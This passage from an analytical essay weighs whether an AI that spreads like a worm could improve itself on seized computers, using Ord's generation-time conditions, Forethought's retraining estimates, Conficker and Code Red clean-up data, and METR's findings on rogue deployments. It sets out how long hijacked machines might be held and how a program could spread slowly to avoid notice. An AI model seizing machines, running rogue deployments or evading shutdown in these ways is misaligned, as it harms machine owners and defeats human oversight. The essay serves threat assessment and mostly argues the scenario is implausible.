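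His observation that nobody has seen a self-sustaining explosion is fair, and it is consistent with the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. His quantitative evidence is much weaker. He calculated his curve of AI progress by putting the growth of computing power into a formula that always produces a smooth result, so the curve could not have shown an acceleration. He also points out that yearly gains on MMLU, the set of exam questions, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose, but gains on any such test have to shrink as scores approach 100 per cent.

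The absence of an explosion so far is weak evidence about what would happen once AI could do all the research. In Forethought's model, even an r well above 1 has little effect while people do most of the work, because better software adds few researchers. The absence is stronger evidence about an AI that spreads today. It would start with the feedback measured in 2026, which was probably too weak to sustain itself, and extra machines would help only to the extent that they relieved a shortage of experiments.

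## How long a round of improvement takes and how long seized machines are kept

An AI system that improves itself on seized computers has to finish each round of improvement before it loses them. The fifth premise of the argument from worms is that rounds are short enough to repeat in the time available. Whether this is true depends on how long a round takes and how long a program keeps using a machine before the owner or someone else stops it.

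### Generation time

Ord uses "generation time", a term borrowed from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, to mean the time one trip around a feedback loop takes. If a microphone is 30 metres from the loudspeaker it feeds, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the feedback grows in steps that each last about a tenth of a second. In AI research, a step might be the months it takes a model to help build its successor.

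Doubling time differs from generation time because it also depends on how much each round improves capability. A loop that doubles capability in one-second rounds has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in two-second rounds, but its generation time is half as long. Doubling time is the generation time divided by log₂ of the factor by which capability grows each round.

The equation for research that feeds on itself has no generation time, because it treats improvement as continuous. In that equation, any growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord proves that this doesn't follow once improvement comes in rounds. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ the amount it adds to A, the system's capability. Growth is singular exactly when the generation times sum to a finite total and the gains sum without limit:

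A(t) has a singularity if and only if Σ Tₙ < ∞ and Σ ΔAₙ = ∞

If the generation times have no finite total, the system completes only a finite number of rounds by any given date, and finitely many finite gains add up to a finite total. If the gains have a finite total, even infinitely many rounds can't raise A by more than that total. Doing extremely well on one condition therefore can't make up for failing the other.

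The table shows two invented systems that both start with A at 2. The first squares A every round, and every round takes three months. The second adds only 1 to A per round, but each round takes half as long as the one before.

| Rounds completed | A, with squaring | Time taken | A, with 1 added | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 months | 3 | 3 months |
| 2 | 16 | 6 months | 4 | 4.5 months |
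| 3 | 256 | 9 months | 5 | 5.25 months |
| 4 | 65,536 | 12 months | 6 | 5.63 months |
| 5 | 4.3 billion | 15 months | 7 | 5.81 months |

The first system's doubling time falls from three months to six weeks, then to three weeks, and keeps halving. Its growth overtakes every exponential, but A is finite on any date. The second system fits infinitely many rounds into six months, so A exceeds any given number before the six months end, even though this system looks weaker than the first. Infinitely many rounds don't always fit into a finite time, even if each is shorter than the last. If the second round takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long as the first, and so on, the total time still grows without limit.

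Ord thinks it very unlikely that real rounds can shrink towards zero length. If they have a minimum length and each one improves A by the same percentage, growth speeds up while the rounds get shorter, settles into a fast exponential once they reach it, and later levels off at some ceiling. Monthly rounds that each raised A by 50 per cent would raise it 130-fold in a year, which could still be alarming. But a system that kept its seized machines for only ten days would lose them before the first monthly round ended.

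Improvement could stop well below the limits of intelligence. Ord suggests that a system might reach the limits of neural networks or silicon chips, or lack training data for skills that people rarely put into words. Flaws in the initial AI might stop the process even earlier.

The shape of a curve isn't enough to identify singular growth, because it depends on the measure. Exponential growth, for example, becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Taking the logarithm of a measure doesn't change whether its growth is singular, since both grow without limit if either does. But METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete with a given reliability, could become infinite simply because the AI had stopped making mistakes on that kind of task, much as Hutter's rescaled chess score does when play becomes perfect.

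Both of Ord's conditions also concern an endless series of rounds, so a few measurements can't show whether either is met. If monthly growth went from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent and kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, A would never reach a singularity, though it might seem to be heading for one. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for reinforcement learning.

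### Seconds and months

Early in the Slammer worm's spread, an infected machine found another vulnerable one about every nine seconds. In Palisade's 2026 demonstration, an AI system took about 54 minutes to make each copy of itself. Training a leading model takes about three months, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and companies at the time released such models one to two years apart. Three months contains about 900,000 of Slammer's nine-second intervals, though the worm ran out of targets after only about 17 doublings.

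Faster spreading does not speed up training. If a worm reached its targets in half a second instead of ten minutes, a three-month training run could start about ten minutes earlier, but it would still take three months.

A system could shorten a round by using seized machines to train faster, so the number and quality of the machines matter, though the speed of the seizure hardly does. On the earlier estimate, however, a million home graphics cards would need about 580 days for a training run on the scale of Grok 4's, even at full efficiency. An AI that moved from a leading data centre to a million home computers would therefore lengthen its rounds, and only a system that started with very little hardware would gain from seizing them.

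In a note it describes as rough, Forethought also estimated how much retraining would delay an intelligence explosion inside an AI company. The estimate starts when AI has fully automated AI research and software is improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table gives the number of months from then until capability becomes infinite in Forethought's model.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace of progress | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
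|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion take two to three times as long, or a little longer, but doesn't prevent it. The delay is much smaller if companies shorten their training runs in advance, by using a twofold gain in efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time instead of a better one in the same time. Forethought's central estimate is that software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Using one more doubling to halve the training time raises the total to six, so acceleration takes only about 20 per cent longer.

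That assumes gradual change. Forethought concludes that the more suddenly automated research arrives, the more retraining slows progress, because nobody has had time to shorten the training runs. An AI that had just seized its computers would probably face the greater delay, since it would have to set up training on unfamiliar and mismatched machines. The model may also overestimate the speed of its later stages, because it treats retraining as continuous, with no minimum length for a run. A minimum of the kind Ord expects would rule out the singularity.

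### Faster ways to improve

A system can improve without training a new model. Ord lists feedback loops with generation times ranging from decades (inventing a new way to print chips) to months (better training methods) to seconds (changes to a harness). A model can also fine-tune its own weights, which means training them a little further rather than from scratch.

The version of Forethought's model without retraining represents improvements that take effect immediately, such as better prompts, better tool use, cheaper inference and perhaps fine-tuning. Forethought thinks these gains could allow a very fast takeoff if they were large enough. Ord doubts that they would be. He thinks changing the harness around a model affects only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects the benefits to run out quickly while the model itself stays the same. He doesn't test this.

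The results described earlier are mostly consistent with his view. The best harnesses in the UK AI Security Institute's tests raised success rates less than twofold, as did shared experience in Anthropic's tests. The gains in the self-improvement experiments that El Louadi describes levelled off after one or two rounds. These results don't show how far one of the strongest models of 2026 could get over hundreds of rounds.

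A system that revised its harness every hour could make 240 revisions in ten days. If each revision gained half as much as the one before, the first five would produce 97 per cent of the total possible gain. A loop with gains that shrink this way fails Ord's condition on gains, however short its rounds become.

Fine-tuning has more potential because it changes the model itself. Reinforcement learning also suits scattered machines, but it needs good problems and reliable ways to score the answers. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that an AI that has passed human ability must produce its own training examples, because humans can no longer provide better ones. Forethought expects this to slow an explosion but not stop it, partly because reinforcement learning can already produce better training data than humans can.

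The fifth premise is most plausible for fine-tuning, because a round might take days instead of months. Nobody knows how much each round would improve the software, or how many rounds would keep improving it.

### How long Conficker lasted

The best long record of how quickly people clean up infected machines comes from the Conficker worm. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) covers 62 countries and uses logs from February 2009 to September 2014. The logs come from servers that defenders set up to receive the infected machines' requests for instructions.

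Microsoft released a patch shortly before the Conficker worm appeared in November 2008, but a third of all machines still didn't have it by January. The number of infected machines peaked around the end of 2010, apparently because the worm had run out of vulnerable ones. After that it fell by 37 per cent a year in the median country, halving about every 18 months. The rate of decline ranged from about 23 per cent a year in the slowest countries to more than 50 per cent in the fastest. Almost a million machines were still infected after six years.

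Several countries set up national centres to help people clean their computers by telling internet providers which customers had infections, but infections there did not fall visibly faster than elsewhere. Asghari and colleagues found that clean-up seemed slower than the replacement of computers running Windows XP.

These figures support the fifth premise less than they appear to, because a botnet's owners can lose control of its machines long before most of them are clean. A program that kept control of its machines for years would have time for many rounds of improvement, but Conficker's owners controlled the whole botnet for about three months, while the infection lasted for years. In late January 2009, Microsoft, internet registries and researchers formed a group that cut the owners off from most of the botnet by blocking or taking over the addresses through which the worm received its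 orders. After the group made two mistakes in March, the owners regained part of the botnet, and in April they used that part to sell fake antivirus software.

If each copy of a worm ran its own AI model, the copies wouldn't need orders from anyone, so the same response might not stop them individually. It could still stop them from improving together, because copies that train a shared model have to exchange changes to its weights. If defenders blocked that traffic, many separate copies would remain, but they would be no better than before.

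Owners would probably also tolerate an active program for less time than they tolerated Conficker. The worm did very little for most of those six years, and Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers judged it too small a threat to act on. An AI that used a graphics card at full power would slow the owner's games and raise the electricity bill.

The machines that stay infected longest may also be of little use to an AI. At the end of 2014, about 15 per cent of the internet addresses with GameoverZeus, a newer botnet, also had Conficker. This may overstate the overlap because different machines can use the same address at different times, and a day-by-day comparison gives 6 per cent. Both figures are high for programs that infected only a small share of all computers. Neglected machines evidently pick up several infections, so an AI might have to share their processors with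 other malware.

### Faster responses

Defenders have sometimes acted much sooner. A kill switch stopped WannaCry after seven hours, but Halstead and Righetti describe it as accidental, so it is poor evidence about planned responses. Code Red is better evidence. Staniford and colleagues estimate that when the worm returned, 12 days after its July outbreak ended, a little under 40 per cent as many machines were vulnerable as before. If owners repaired their machines at a constant rate, the average one stayed vulnerable for about 13 days. Home users might take longer, because those machines were web servers, many with professional administrators, and the outbreak had been in the news.

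Companies that run AI systems can respond faster still, because they control the hardware. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of the most capable models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It published the report shortly before the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together for days.

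METR studied agents on their developers' computers, so its conclusion doesn't cover a system spread across a million homes. The conclusion is more relevant to an AI that tried to take over a data centre, where a few operators can switch off a great deal of computing power at once.

### Ten million machine-days

No one has measured how long owners would leave an AI training at full power on their machines. Ten days is a reasonable assumption for an active and widely reported program, since it is not far below the average implied by repairs after the Code Red worm. The true figure could be several times longer or shorter.

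A million machines held for an average of ten days supply ten million machine-days. The training run in the earlier example would keep a million home graphics cards busy for 580 days, or 580 million machine-days. The seized machines would therefore supply about 1.7 per cent of that, even if no computing power were wasted. The table shows how this share changes if owners take longer to respond.

| Average time held | Machine-days from a million machines | Share of the run at full efficiency | Share at a tenth of the efficiency |
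|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 10 million | 1.7% | 0.17% |
| 100 days | 100 million | 17% | 1.7% |
| 778 days, from Conficker's median rate of decline | 778 million | 134% | 13% |

The run would finish only at Conficker's rate and full efficiency, and even then it would take almost three years because the number of machines would keep falling.

The program could replace the machines it lost. If it kept each one for ten days on average, it would have to seize 100,000 new machines a day to keep a million working, or 58 million by the end of the run. Conficker infected about ten million. Owners would also repair their machines, as they did in response to Code Red, so the supply of easy targets would shrink unless the program kept finding new flaws.

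The result is very different for smaller models. Ten million machine-days would be enough to repeat the training of Covenant-72B about 18 times at full efficiency, or nearly twice at a tenth of that efficiency. A system could therefore complete several rounds of improvement before losing its machines, if rounds of this size produced a better model than the one it started with. For the reasons given earlier, a new model trained at this scale is unlikely to be better, but fine-tuning could more plausibly produce an improvement.

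A program that seized one of the largest data centres could do about half of the Grok 4 run in ten days and all of it in 19. It would have to hold the data centre for all 19 days, while the data centre's operators lost the use of some of the most expensive computers in the world. Even then it would have completed only one round, and the fifth premise requires several.

### Spreading slowly and unnoticed

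A defender of the argument could answer that the program might spread slowly and use only a little of each machine, so that nobody noticed it. Conficker makes this reply fairly credible, since owners left many of its infections alone for years.

But a program that used a tenth of each machine's power would work a tenth as fast, so the 580-day training run would take about 16 years on a million machines, or 580 days on ten million if it never lost any. Either way, the program would have to stay hidden for far longer than a worm takes to spread. The original argument relied on speed because an AI that reached most vulnerable machines in minutes would leave people no time to respond. A slower program would give them months or years. In that time they could repair machines for unrelated reasons, and anyone who discovered the program could alert everyone else.

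A long training run also gives other AI developers time to move ahead. If the program lost machines at the rate Conficker did, the run would take three years. In that time, the world's supply of AI chips will grow roughly 30-fold if it keeps growing about 3.3-fold a year. Unless the program had found much better training methods, it would finish with a model about as capable as one that xAI released in 2025.
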